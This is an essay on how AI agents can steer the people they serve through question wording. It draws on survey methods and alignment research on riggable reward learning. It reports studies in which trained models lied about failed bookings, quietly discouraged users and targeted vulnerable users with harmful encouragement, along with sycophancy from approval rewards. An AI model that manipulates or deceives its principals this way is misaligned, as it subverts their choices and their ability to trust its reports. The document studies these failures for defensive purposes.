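A survey respondent can do little except answer or refuse, but the director can ask what "something else" includes, reject all the options, or notice that the agent keeps returning to deletion. People do resist AI models in practice. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examines real conversations in which the AI tries to steer what happens next. When people used it as an assistant, they went along in 34.4% of conversations and contradicted it in 30.1%. It also found that steering became more common over time and that more people followed the suggestions.

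Asking back is a strong defence against the kind of steering Banchio and colleagues describe. Once the director hears that the addresses could go into an archive, the average value of "something else" no longer matters. Asking back is a weaker defence against omission, because the agent also writes the reply and might leave archiving out again.

Refusing works best when walking away would do the principal little harm. When Banchio and colleagues let users leave without choosing anything, the assistant's best policy changed so that it sometimes had to show a list of at least three choices, and every option had some chance of appearing by name. A director who needs the appeal to go out on Monday can't refuse so easily.

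Noticing a pattern is the least reliable defence. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, only 22% of the people an openly persuasive chatbot tried to influence reported any bias, and only 15% did when the chatbot hid its intent. If an agent's choice of questions raises its principal's approval rate from 50% to 70%, the principal might approve seven requests out of ten. But someone with an even chance of approving each request would approve at least seven out of ten 17% of the time, so the count wouldn't prove that the agent had steered them. The principal also doesn't know how often they would have agreed if the questions had been neutral.

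A warning can help if it is specific. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no warning and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as an AI, but by only 6.3 points when people could read its instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the general warning and the "Sponsored" labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 6 points, which could be due to chance. A more specific warning is a plausible reason for the different results, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show this.

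Even the specific warning only halved the effect, and the chatbot did not know which participants had received it. An agent that reads its principal's replies could notice that its principal had become suspicious and change its approach. On the other hand, participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas a suspicious principal could end the conversation at once.

The director's ability to adapt is therefore a real protection when there are few options and the director has time to ask about them. It is much weaker across hundreds of routine approvals, because the agent can use every earlier exchange to write the next question, while the director looks back at those exchanges only after suspecting something.

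## When the questioner gains from a particular answer

An agent has a reason to steer the director towards deleting the addresses only if the answer "delete" benefits the agent or its provider. Survey organizations avoid this problem by using interviewers who gain nothing from the answers. An AI agent can have a stake in the answer because its provider has commercial interests, because it is rewarded for winning approval or finishing tasks, or because it learns its goals from the person it serves.

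The most familiar case is commercial. Suppose the company that provides the charity's agent also sells data storage by the record. It earns more if the director keeps all 4,000 addresses, so it might instruct the agent to call them "supporters". The book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests how people react when they learn of such an interest. Participants could keep their chosen book or take a dollar, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. Among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one keeper in seven. Most keepers didn't change their minds, and some of those who did may have taken the dollar out of annoyance.

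Users can sometimes counter a commercial instruction with a short request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier tests of sponsored recommendations on twelve AI models. In all twelve, a user request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the instruction's effect, except when the sponsored product was harmful.

Developers can also create a stake without meaning to. In *reinforcement learning*, a model receives a score for each response and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. If the score depends on finishing the task, training favours questions that get a quick "go ahead". If it depends on users' approval, training favours agreeing with whatever the director already seems to prefer. The agent keeps these habits after training ends, even though it no longer receives rewards.

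An AI's stake in the answer is subtlest when it learns its goal from its principal and is then judged by how well it achieves that goal, because it does better if it learns an easy goal.

### The banker and the doctor

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever career that parent names. The child can expect a reward of 10 from aiming to be a banker and 1 from aiming to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career with the higher expected reward by asking the mother, while appearing only to seek advice.

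A way of learning a goal is *riggable* if the learner can shift the expected result by its own choices, and *unriggable* if it cannot. It is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the learner's questions merely reveal. To state this formally, let *h* be a complete history of what the learner does and observes, and *R* a reward function, which scores every history by how well it meets some goal. A policy *π* is the learner's rule for choosing actions. The expected goal under *π* is:

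Σ P(*h* | *π*) × P(*R* | *h*) × *R*, summed over all *h* and *R*

The process is unriggable if this expression is the same for every policy, both at the start and after any partial history. It is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities P(*R* | *w*), one set for each possible world *w*, such that:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *w*) × P(*w* | *h*), summed over all *w*

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not hold. The child's method of asking one parent can have any of these properties, depending on what the child believes beforehand:

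| What the child believes | Expected goal if it asks the mother | Expected goal if it asks the father | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
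| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the middle row, the parents may disagree, and then the career depends on which parent the child asks. But the child can't tell in advance which parent will give the more rewarding answer.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained a simulated agent in a grid of twelve squares. Money worth 10 to a banker lay one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lay one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east. Each ordinary step cost 0.1. An agent that asked nobody kept a goal that was half banker and half doctor. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct, and compared this agent with one whose goal was, by definition, whatever the mother would say:

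| What the agents believe | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

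In the first row, the ordinary agent asks a question whose answer it already knows, because "banker" becomes its goal only if it asks. The detour loses the agent 0.4 points whichever career is right. In the second row, it avoids a question because it knows the answer would be inconvenient. A consulting agent could do the same by never asking about former donors.

### Choosing the wording chooses the goal

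The two parents can stand for two wordings. Suppose the director would agree to delete a set of records if the agent called them "dead addresses", but not if it called them "quiet supporters". Deleting the records takes one command and scores 10 for the agent, while keeping them means sorting them and scores 1. If the agent knows how the director would answer each question, it can choose its own goal through its choice of wording. It can then truthfully report that it asked the director and followed the answer.

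The agent does not need to know the director that well. In the invented split ballot, 60% of charity heads said yes to the "dead addresses" wording and 50% to the "quiet supporters" wording. An agent that knew only these percentages would expect to score 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 with the first wording and 5.5 with the second. A net change in answers between two wordings is enough to make the process riggable.

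If the marginals were equal, the agent could rig the process only after learning from earlier requests which phrases worked on this director. As an agent gets to know its principal, it can ask better questions, but it also learns how to rig them.

### Tossing a coin for the wording

The developer could choose the wording by coin toss instead of leaving it to the agent. On heads, the director reads "dead addresses" and says yes, and on tails, the director reads "quiet supporters" and says no. The chance of deletion is 50% and the agent's expected score is 5.5, whatever the agent would have preferred, so the process is unriggable. It is even uninfluenceable, because the coin toss counts as one of the facts about the world that determine the goal.

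But the director who gets heads loses 4,000 records, and the same director, with the same wishes, keeps them on tails. With the coin, the questioner can't steer the answer, but the framing still affects it. "Uninfluenceable" means that the learner cannot affect the goal, so an uninfluenceable goal can still depend on how the question happened to be phrased.

Even the protection against the questioner holds only if the agent does not write both wordings, does not ask again after an unwelcome reply, and has no say in what heads and tails mean. A chess example from Armstrong and colleagues shows why the last condition is needed. A coin decides whether an agent plays white or black, and normally the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable,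 but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Their general remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. For example, people could tell an agent to pursue the goal they would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. For the charity, the goal could be whatever the director would have answered to a fixed template. This removes the agent's influence and the element of chance, but the template's framing then determines the answer. In the grid, the comparison agent did well because the researchers had stipulated that the mother was right.

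### Early work on influence and user feedback

In the banker example, the parents' answers are fixed and the child can only choose between them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider people whose preferences change, partly because of what an AI does. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. His first reaction is worth −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and his reaction to each later showing is worth +100. Three showings add up to +100, so a system that maximizes the total, with each reaction scored when it occurs, will convert him.

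Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an AI should optimize when preferences can change. Each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One allows the system to act only in ways that every version of the person would accept in place of inaction. In Bob's case, no action meets that condition, so the system can only do nothing.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to influence people. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and they tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted this. The model learned to claim that the booking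 had succeeded. Sometimes it instead ignored the failure and asked for more information, or tried to discourage the user from going with a question such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

The researchers then had another AI remove problematic conversations from the training data. This stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to divert users from booking instead, which seems harder to detect. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users and encourage them harmfully, while behaving well with nearly everyone else.

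### Results from 2025 and 2026

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept such behaviour in check. The update had done well in trials with a small number of users, who liked the model. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. Because the company made several changes at once, it is unclear how much the ratings alone contributed.

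Other evidence confirms that approval can reward the wrong thing. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward based on these ratings would therefore encourage such conversations, though the study doesn't show how a model trained on that reward would behave.

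An approval reward may also discourage questions altogether. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In a small study, the developers found that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved their reaction for the final answer. A model that predicted thumbs-up therefore scored a long answer higher than a clarifying question. The developers decided not to train directly on such predictions. An agent trained on them might delete the addresses without asking, much as the agent in the grid avoided both parents.

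The closest evidence on rewards for finishing a task comes from *LOGIGEN* (2026), in which agents learned to carry out requests from a simulated customer. One agent trained with a customer whose replies were nearly predictable, and another with a customer whose replies varied more. The first agent earned higher rewards in training, but when a different AI model played the customer, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked partway through training and then fell sharply. The second agent's score had no such drop and eventually overtook the first's.

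*LOGIGEN* attributes the drop to the first agent having learned to phrase its queries so that this particular customer gave favourable replies. The drop shows that the agent had adapted to one respondent, but not how much of that adaptation was in its wording. The agent also earned its reward only for reaching the correct result, so a favourable reply was probably a useful hint rather than a careless yes. A real agent that kept training on one director's replies would also have a single respondent to adapt to.

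In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues examined what happens when a model can't distinguish users who want to be told they are right from those who don't. They trained a small Qwen model on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied only the share who secretly wanted validation, from 0% to 50%. They then gave it 1,000 online posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. Other readers had judged half of these people to be at fault. Before training, the model cleared about 34% of those at fault without naming anything they had done wrong. Training without validation-seekers left that figure unchanged, and each 10 percentage points added to their share raised it by 3 to 4 points.

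Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Among people at fault, the rate rose by 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who made no such request. When the model could see each user's aim during training, it mostly targeted the validation-seekers, like the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It cleared at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Widely used sycophancy tests did not detect the change.

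A director who writes "be frank with me" may therefore get little benefit if the agreeableness comes from training. The two results don't conflict, because the request that stopped sponsored recommendations worked against a different kind of stake and asked for a table instead of honesty.

Together, these studies provide strong evidence that rewarding models for approval changes what they tell people. The evidence that it changes how they word questions is much weaker, consisting mainly of the discouraging questions about bookings and the indirect result from *LOGIGEN*. In both cases, a language model played the user.

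### An AI that wants only what its principal wants

Someone might object that badly chosen rewards cause these faults. An AI that wants only what its principal wants would gain nothing from one answer over another, so it would be like a disinterested interviewer, and the comparison with surveys would hold again.

The objection depends on what "wants what its principal wants" means. An AI that pursues whatever the director ends up saying has the same stake as the child in the banker example. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that aims to satisfy Alice, who has asked for help with eating healthily. The assistant soothes her worries about her health because this satisfies her more than encouragement to eat well would, and she does end up satisfied. An AI has no stake only if it cares about wishes that its own questions cannot alter. Suppose the charity's agent cares about wishes of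 that kind.

An AI that cares about the director still has to choose a wording, and its choice may not be neutral. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) analyses a mathematical model in which an assistant shares a human's goal but has to learn about it. The assistant can still do best by interfering with what the human sees, for example to learn her preferences from her reactions, or because she decides irrationally. The first reason disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences, as the director can. The second might lead a well-meaning AI to leave out an option that it expects the director to choose in haste. Shared goals therefore don't guarantee a balanced question, but any slant would be meant to serve the director.

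The agent may also be wrong about what the director wants, and a loaded question can hide the mistake. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the director would want deletion on reflection, and it asks about "dead addresses". A director who wants deletion says yes 95% of the time. A director who doesn't says yes 60% of the time, but would say yes to a neutral question only 10% of the time. After a yes, the probability that the director wants deletion is 0.76/(0.76 + 0.12), or 86%. An agent that overlooked the effect of its wording would calculate 0.76/(0.76 + 0.02), or 97%. This is a serious problem only while the agent misjudges its wording. If it knew how loaded the phrase was, it would have every reason to ask the neutral question, whereas an agent that gained from deletion would have a reason not to.

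Finally, a word can affect an answer whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) distinguishes situations in which deliberate actions can easily cause harm from those in which unintended ones can. For example, making people type "Delete my_repo" before they erase a code repository prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. A director with mixed feelings can be swayed by both deliberate and unintended wording. The phrase "dead addresses" has the same effect whether the agent uses it because database managers talk like that or because it wants a yes.

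This argument shows that the effect remains, but not that it points in any particular direction. The accidental slants of an agent with no stake in the answer need not all favour deletion. When the agent does have a stake, training selects the slants that earn reward, and filtering out the obvious ones may leave the subtle ones, as happened with the bookings. Removing the stake is therefore well worth doing, though the director would still be exposed to unintended wording effects, roughly as a survey respondent is.

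## Testing questions that an AI writes during the conversation

Survey designers catch many unintended wording effects by *pretesting*, or trying out questions before use to find misunderstandings and faults. Presser, Couper and colleagues (2004), in *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions*, call pretesting the only way to learn in advance whether a questionnaire causes problems for interviewers or respondents. The charity's agent writes its question about the 4,000 addresses seconds before the director reads it, so nobody has pretested it.

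### How a pretest improves a flawed question

*Cognitive Interviewing* (Willis, 1999) uses the draft question "How many times have you talked to a doctor in the last 12 months?" as an example. A pretest soon reveals faults in this simple-looking question.

Designers often start with *expert review*, in which survey specialists read the draft and predict what will go wrong. A specialist might notice that "talked" is vague and that "doctor" could include a chiropractor. Expert review is quick, but the specialists are guessing how other people will read the question. Under the standard in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Questionnaire Testing and Evaluation Methods for Censuses and Surveys*, expert review does not count as a pretest because respondents take no part. Staff may rely on it alone only when they have no time for anything else.

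The next step is *cognitive interviewing*, in which people answer the draft and explain how they understood it and reached their answer. In a *think-aloud* interview, they say whatever goes through their mind while the interviewer says almost nothing. In Willis's illustration, one person wonders whether talking to a neighbour who is a doctor counts. They remember a yearly check-up, an appointment about a bad knee and another about a cough, which was probably within the year. They also mention taking their children to the paediatrician and visiting a chiropractor, and they can't settle on a number. The answer is two or three if only their own visits to physicians count, but seven or eight if the chiropractor and, say, four trips with the children count too.

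Interviewers can also use probes. Willis suggests asking what a term means to the person, how sure they are of their answer, or how they would put the question in their own words. The probes need neutral wording too. "Did you think the question was asking just about physicians?" suggests one reading, so Willis would also offer the alternative, that it was asking about any type of health professional.

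After about fifteen interviews, the designers look for problems that several people had and rewrite the question. They might try "In the last 12 months, how many times have you seen a medical doctor about your own health?" This fixes the problems with the neighbour and the children, and probably the one with the chiropractor. If a second round with new people showed that some count telephone appointments and others do not, the designers would revise the question again.

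Once interviewers are using the question, researchers can use *behaviour coding*, listening to interviews and counting signs of trouble, such as people asking what a question means. If 30 people in 100 ask whether the paediatrician counts, the question needs more work. But someone who includes the children's appointments without asking shows no sign of trouble. The U.S. Census Bureau warns that behaviour coding can miss such misunderstandings because respondents and interviewers tend not to notice them.

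### Why this fails for a question with one reader

All of this assumes that there is time to test the question before anyone relies on the answers, and that many people will answer it. If 15 people test each of two drafts and 1,000 people then answer the final version, the survey needs 30 test interviews for 1,000 answers. Testing the agent's question in the same way would take 30 interviews for one answer, and the appeal would have gone out before they were finished.

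More time would not solve the problem. The people in the pretest would have to stand in for a director who has read the agent's earlier messages, knows which donors telephoned last week and promised the trustees a tidy list. A stranger might understand "dead addresses" but interpret it differently from the director. The agent can't pretest the question on the director either, because the director would then have read the faulty draft before seeing the revision. What the agent learned about "dead" would also be of little use for its next question, which might be about invoices.

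Expert review carries over best because it needs no respondents. A colleague of the director's could check each question before the agent sends it. *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check. During practice interviews, GPT-4o suggested up to three follow-up questions at a time, and a researcher chose which to ask and could edit it first. But a charity that uses an agent to save work may have nobody free to do this, and even a colleague who checked each question would be guessing how the director would read it.

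### Auditing a sample of the questions

If nobody can test each question, a developer can still test the system that writes them, by collecting a sample of its questions and counting the faults. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, did this for two AI interviewers, their own system SparkMe and an existing one called MimiTalk. Each had interviewed 35 people about AI in their work. Anugraha and colleagues define a leading question as one that introduces new content, assumes something the person has not said, or evaluates their response. They had an AI judge score the questions from 1 to 5:

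- **1, strongly leading:** the question suggests a specific answer, and the reply raises reasonable doubt about whether it reflects the person's own experience.
- **2, mildly leading:** the question suggests a direction, but the reply shows no sign that the person simply went along with it.
- **3 to 5, clean:** the question keeps to the topic or builds on what the person has said, without assumptions or evaluations.

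The researchers then merged the three clean scores into a single score of 3. SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973. The judge gave the lowest score, for strongly leading questions, to only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's. But SparkMe's average means that about 4 in 100 of its questions were at least mildly leading. At that rate, an agent that asked 40 questions would have about an 80% chance of asking at least one leading question.

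The judge was probably too harsh on one of the two SparkMe questions with the lowest score. It began "It's interesting that prompt writing has become an important skill for you", and Anugraha and colleagues describe the question's influence as mild. People can notice such an error by reading the few questions that the judge marked down, but they would have to read all the others to find a leading question that it had missed.

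Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research also read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had asked the questions. They rated how well the questions avoided leading the participant. On a five-point scale, where 3 meant occasional mildly leading wording and 4 meant almost none, SparkMe averaged 3.75 and MimiTalk 4.20, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts agreed only moderately, with a coefficient of 0.483 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

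In their written comments, they also favoured MimiTalk on this point, describing its questions as shorter and more neutral, and some of SparkMe's as wordy or heavily framed. However, they rated SparkMe much higher for building on what people had said, at 4.00 against 2.95. These findings may be connected, since a question that builds on someone's answer usually has to restate it, and the restatement can be slanted.

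The definition of a leading question suits research interviews better than consultations. If the director has never mentioned deleting anything, "Should I delete the addresses that haven't replied in three years?" introduces new content and so counts as leading. But the agent can't get approval for a plan without describing it. The rubric also has no criterion for whether a question leaves out an important option, such as archiving. And a question gets the lowest score only if the reply is suspicious, but a director who has been led may say, "Yes, go ahead."

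Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, used a longer list of faults. They studied the kind of interview that software designers use to learn what people want from a product. Trained interviewers had asked people how they choose an apartment, a restaurant, a hiking trail or a clinic. GPT-4o, given little guidance, wrote follow-up questions for 20 points in these conversations. Online raters found them about as relevant, clear and informative as the interviewers' questions.

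Shen and colleagues then listed 14 common mistakes, including jargon, vague wording and failing to consider alternatives. GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote questions to avoid one particular mistake, and raters preferred GPT-4o's version in 87 of 128 pairs. Avoiding all 14 at once was much harder. GPT-4o wrote 30 questions with that aim and judged that only one succeeded. It judged that 22 failed to consider alternatives, the mistake that would lead the charity's agent to overlook archiving. No short question can avoid every mistake, though, and the analyst found this one in all 30 of the human interviewers' questions that they checked.

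The researchers also compared GPT-4o with the analyst as a judge of those 30 questions. Both checked every question for 14 mistakes, and they agreed on 81% of the 420 judgements. Much of that agreement could be chance, because some mistakes were very common and others rare. If each had reported every mistake as often as they actually did, but independently of the other, they would have agreed about 68% of the time. For example, the analyst found five questions unsuited to the person being interviewed and GPT-4o found none, yet they agreed on 25 of the 30.

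The list of 14 mistakes does not include leading questions, so a heavily slanted question could pass all 14 tests. A developer auditing an agent would need a list that covers slanted wording and missing options, and would also need a judge who knows what the options were.

### How much a clean audit proves

Suppose auditors check 300 of an agent's questions and find no faults. The true fault rate could still be close to 1%, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of producing 300 clean questions (0.99^300). At a fault rate of 1%, the chance of at least one fault in the next 40 questions is 33% (1 − 0.99^40).

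As a rule of thumb, *n* questions without a fault rule out fault rates above about 3/*n*, with the usual 5% risk of error. Larger audits give these limits:

| Questions audited without finding a fault | Highest fault rate still plausible | Chance of at least one fault in 40 questions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 70% |
| 300 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 11% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 1% |

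The last two columns show the worst plausible case, and the agent may be much better. But those figures hold only if the auditors notice every fault. If the auditors miss half, a clean audit of 300 questions only rules out fault rates above about 2%, and the chance of at least one fault in 40 questions could be as high as 55%.

The calculation also assumes that the audited questions are a random sample of the kind the agent will later ask. Suppose the 300 questions were all about meeting times and the layout of letters, and the agent slants one in ten of its questions about deleting records. The audit would miss this, yet the chance of at least one slanted question in 40 about deletions would be over 98%. An agent that has spent months learning which phrases its director responds to may also word its questions differently from a newly deployed agent. A developer could reduce this problem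 by sampling real conversations, with the principals' consent, for as long as the agent is in use.

Audits are therefore useful for comparing systems and finding common faults. From an audit, the director can learn roughly how often the agent asks a bad question, but not whether the question on the screen is bad.

### Trying questions on simulated respondents

A developer could also test questions on AI models that play respondents. This takes seconds instead of weeks, so an agent could do it during a conversation.

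Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* They had GPT-4.1 play each of the 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using each person's background and their answers to 258 questions. The simulated respondents then answered 22 questions from the 2026 survey that were not in the 2025 one. The researchers registered these predictions before anyone had taken the 2026 survey, so the model couldn't have seen the results. They later compared the predictions with the answers of 1,161 residents.

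They measured success by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. When they ranked the questions by average answer, the simulated and real lists had a correlation of 0.71. When they ranked them by variance, or how much people's answers differed, it was only 0.31, which could be due to chance. Two random halves of the real respondents had correlations of 0.98 for average answer and 0.92 for variance, so the shortfall came from the simulation and not from noise in the survey.

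A survey designer with too many draft questions could use such rankings to find those that nearly everyone would answer the same way. But the rankings describe a population, and the charity's agent has only one director to question. Bafna and colleagues also did not test whether simulated respondents can reveal comprehension problems or replace cognitive interviews. They did not compare different wordings of the same question either, and leave that to future research.

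The errors they found suggest that simulated respondents would be poor at revealing confusion. The model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but 56% said they knew nothing. A simulated director might likewise know that the software stops all mail to archived contacts, and so not make the mistake the pretest is meant to find. The largest errors were on questions that depended on local circumstances, such as how many neighbours people knew by name. The agent's question about the old addresses also depends on local circumstances.

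Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, simulated the cognitive interviews as well. In their system, AI models write the questions, play respondents with different backgrounds, probe their answers and review the transcripts for problems. The system reported problems with five of 13 questions from an earlier pretest, but that count alone does not show whether it found the problems that real people had.

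One of its revisions shows how such a pretest can go wrong. The draft stated that Congress "acts in the best interests of the citizens", which a simulated respondent found too general. The AI reviewer suggested that Congress "consistently prioritizes citizens' best interests over political agendas". This is more specific but also a stronger claim, and "political agendas" is a loaded phrase. Someone who thinks Congress usually serves the public could agree with the first statement and reject the second. Adhikari and colleagues concluded that pretesting added little because the AI's first drafts were already good. Another possible reason is that a model playing the respondents tends to understand the words as it did when it wrote them.

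After every second exchange in an interview, SparkMe simulates three ways the conversation could continue and favours the questions expected to yield the most information in the fewest turns. Anugraha and colleagues do not expect the simulated replies to match what a particular person will say, but the charity's agent could use the same method to check its wording. Suppose a simulated director agrees to delete a group of records in eight runs out of ten when they are called "dead addresses", but in only four when they are called "quiet supporters". An agent with no stake in the decision could then look for a more neutral phrase, while one that gains from deletion could choose "dead addresses" because it makes agreement more likely.

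### Using pretested questions and leaving only the probes free

Developers could limit how much the agent improvises instead of testing what it improvises. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the software behind the student interviews that Guven and colleagues conducted. Researchers write the main questions in advance and can have the software ask them word for word. They provide only examples of probes, and the AI writes the ones it uses. Before the real interviews, researchers can run the whole guide on simulated respondents, or write the replies themselves to see how the software handles a particular situation.

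An agent developer could similarly pretest a set of questions about common decisions, such as deleting records or spending money. Thousands of principals would then read the same questions, so proper cognitive interviews would again be worth the effort.

One loss is that developers may not be able to test every question in advance. Shen and colleagues examined 146 of the human interviewers' questions to see how much of the earlier conversation someone would need to understand them. Only 71 made sense on their own, and the other 75 depended on something said earlier. If an agent's questions are similar, developers could write at most about half of them in advance, and probably fewer, since they may not foresee the need for every question that makes sense on its own.

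The agent would also be unable to use the director's own words. A pretested question might refer to "inactive contacts" when the director always says "the Christmas card people", and the director might not realize that these are the same people. The software that Gårdhus and colleagues built can reword a main question to reflect what the person has already said. This makes the conversation more natural, but nobody has tested the new question.

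Letting the agent write its own probes also weakens the protection that pretesting provides. After a pretested question about the old addresses, the agent could still improvise a slanted probe such as "So you'd like them gone, correct?" Developers could also pretest a few standard probes, such as "What would you like to happen to them?" Each restriction of this kind makes the agent safer but less able to respond to what the director has just said.

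### Putting the pretest into the conversation

The agent could instead probe the director's understanding after the answer and before acting on it. Suppose the director says, "Yes, delete the dead ones," and the agent asks, "What did you take 'dead' to mean?" The director says, "The ones that bounce," but the agent meant everyone who has not replied in three years. If only 600 of the 4,000 addresses bounce, the probe stops the agent from deleting 3,400 records that the director didn't mean to delete. No audit would have found the problem, because it came from how this particular director read the message. Willis also defends improvised probes, because the most productive ones often arise during the interview and nobody could have planned them.

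The effect of probing on the answer matters more here than in a pretest, where researchers use the interview to judge the question and can ignore the answer. Garas, Blair and Conrad (2003) note that in a strict think-aloud interview, the interviewer only gives instructions and reminds people to keep talking, and so should have little influence on what they say. Cognitive interviewers usually do much more. According to Willis, even thinking aloud can change how people answer, because they put in more effort and justify themselves more than usual. The extra effort may be welcome when 4,000 records are at risk, but the experiment by Austin and colleagues showed that explaining an answer can also change it.

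The wording of the probe matters too. "By 'dead', did you mean anyone who hasn't replied?" invites the director to accept the agent's meaning, as many people did in the experiment by Conrad, Davis and colleagues. Saving the probe for the end of the conversation would keep it from influencing the answer, but Willis warns that by then people may have forgotten what they were thinking and may make up an explanation.

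Probes also reveal misunderstandings better than they reveal slanted wording. The director may know which addresses the agent means and still have said yes because "dead" made them sound worthless. Asking "How did you arrive at that answer?" would reveal this only if the director had noticed the word's effect.

The most serious weakness is that the same agent writes the question, decides whether to probe and judges the reply. Suppose it asks for approval 100 times, and the director wants to say yes in 50 cases and no in the other 50. Misunderstandings reverse one answer in five in each group. The director then says yes 50 times and no 50 times, with 10 mistakes in each. If the agent probes only after a no and clears up every misunderstanding it finds, the 10 mistaken refusals become approvals. The agent ends up with 60 approvals instead of 50, 10 of them still mistaken, so probing only refusals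 shifts the results in its favour even if every probe is neutral.

Developers can prevent this by taking the decision away from the agent. They could require a probe before every permanent deletion, whatever the director has said, and have a person or a separate system judge the reply. Requiring a probe after every question would double the number of questions, and the director would probably soon answer the probes as carelessly as the requests.

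## Checks that work with a single respondent

Probes catch misunderstandings better than they catch slanted wording. To check for slanted wording, the agent could describe the same plan in the opposite way and ask again, although the director's first answer can influence the second.

### One plan described in opposite ways

Suppose the agent proposes a tool that would permanently delete the useless addresses among the 4,000. It writes, "The tool sorts 90% of records correctly. Shall I run it?" and the director says yes. Later it writes, "The tool sorts 10% of records wrongly. Shall I run it?" and the director says no. Both messages describe 3,600 correct decisions and 400 mistakes.

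The agent may infer that it doesn't have a dependable instruction. It can't obey both answers, and it isn't entitled to pick the one it prefers. It should leave the records alone and give the director both figures in one message.

If the director answers yes to one wording and no to the next, the agent cannot infer that the wording caused the change, because people also contradict themselves through inattention. If the director has a settled view but answers against it 10% of the time, a yes followed by a no will occur 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), whichever view the director holds.

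Researchers who study choices separate such slips from real preferences by asking each question twice. *Individual true and error model* describes this method's assumption that a person has true preferences at any given time but may answer each question against them with some probability. How often the two answers to the same question differ then indicates how often the person slips. If the director said yes both times to "90% correctly" and no both times to "10% wrongly", slips alone would produce that pattern less than 1% of the time (0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0081). This holds only if the slips are independent. If the director only repeats remembered answers, the second round adds no evidence, and the figure stays at the 9% from asking once.

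The agent also cannot infer that the director is irrational, because logically equivalent descriptions can imply different things. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, had 597 Americans read either that girls do as well as boys at maths or that boys do as well as girls. Both statements assert equality, but each treats the group named last as the standard. People who were better at working out what such sentences imply were more likely to say that group had more natural skill. Similarly, "90% correctly" may suggest that most tools do worse, and "10% wrongly" that most do better, so each of the director's answers could be a sensible response to what the message seemed to imply.

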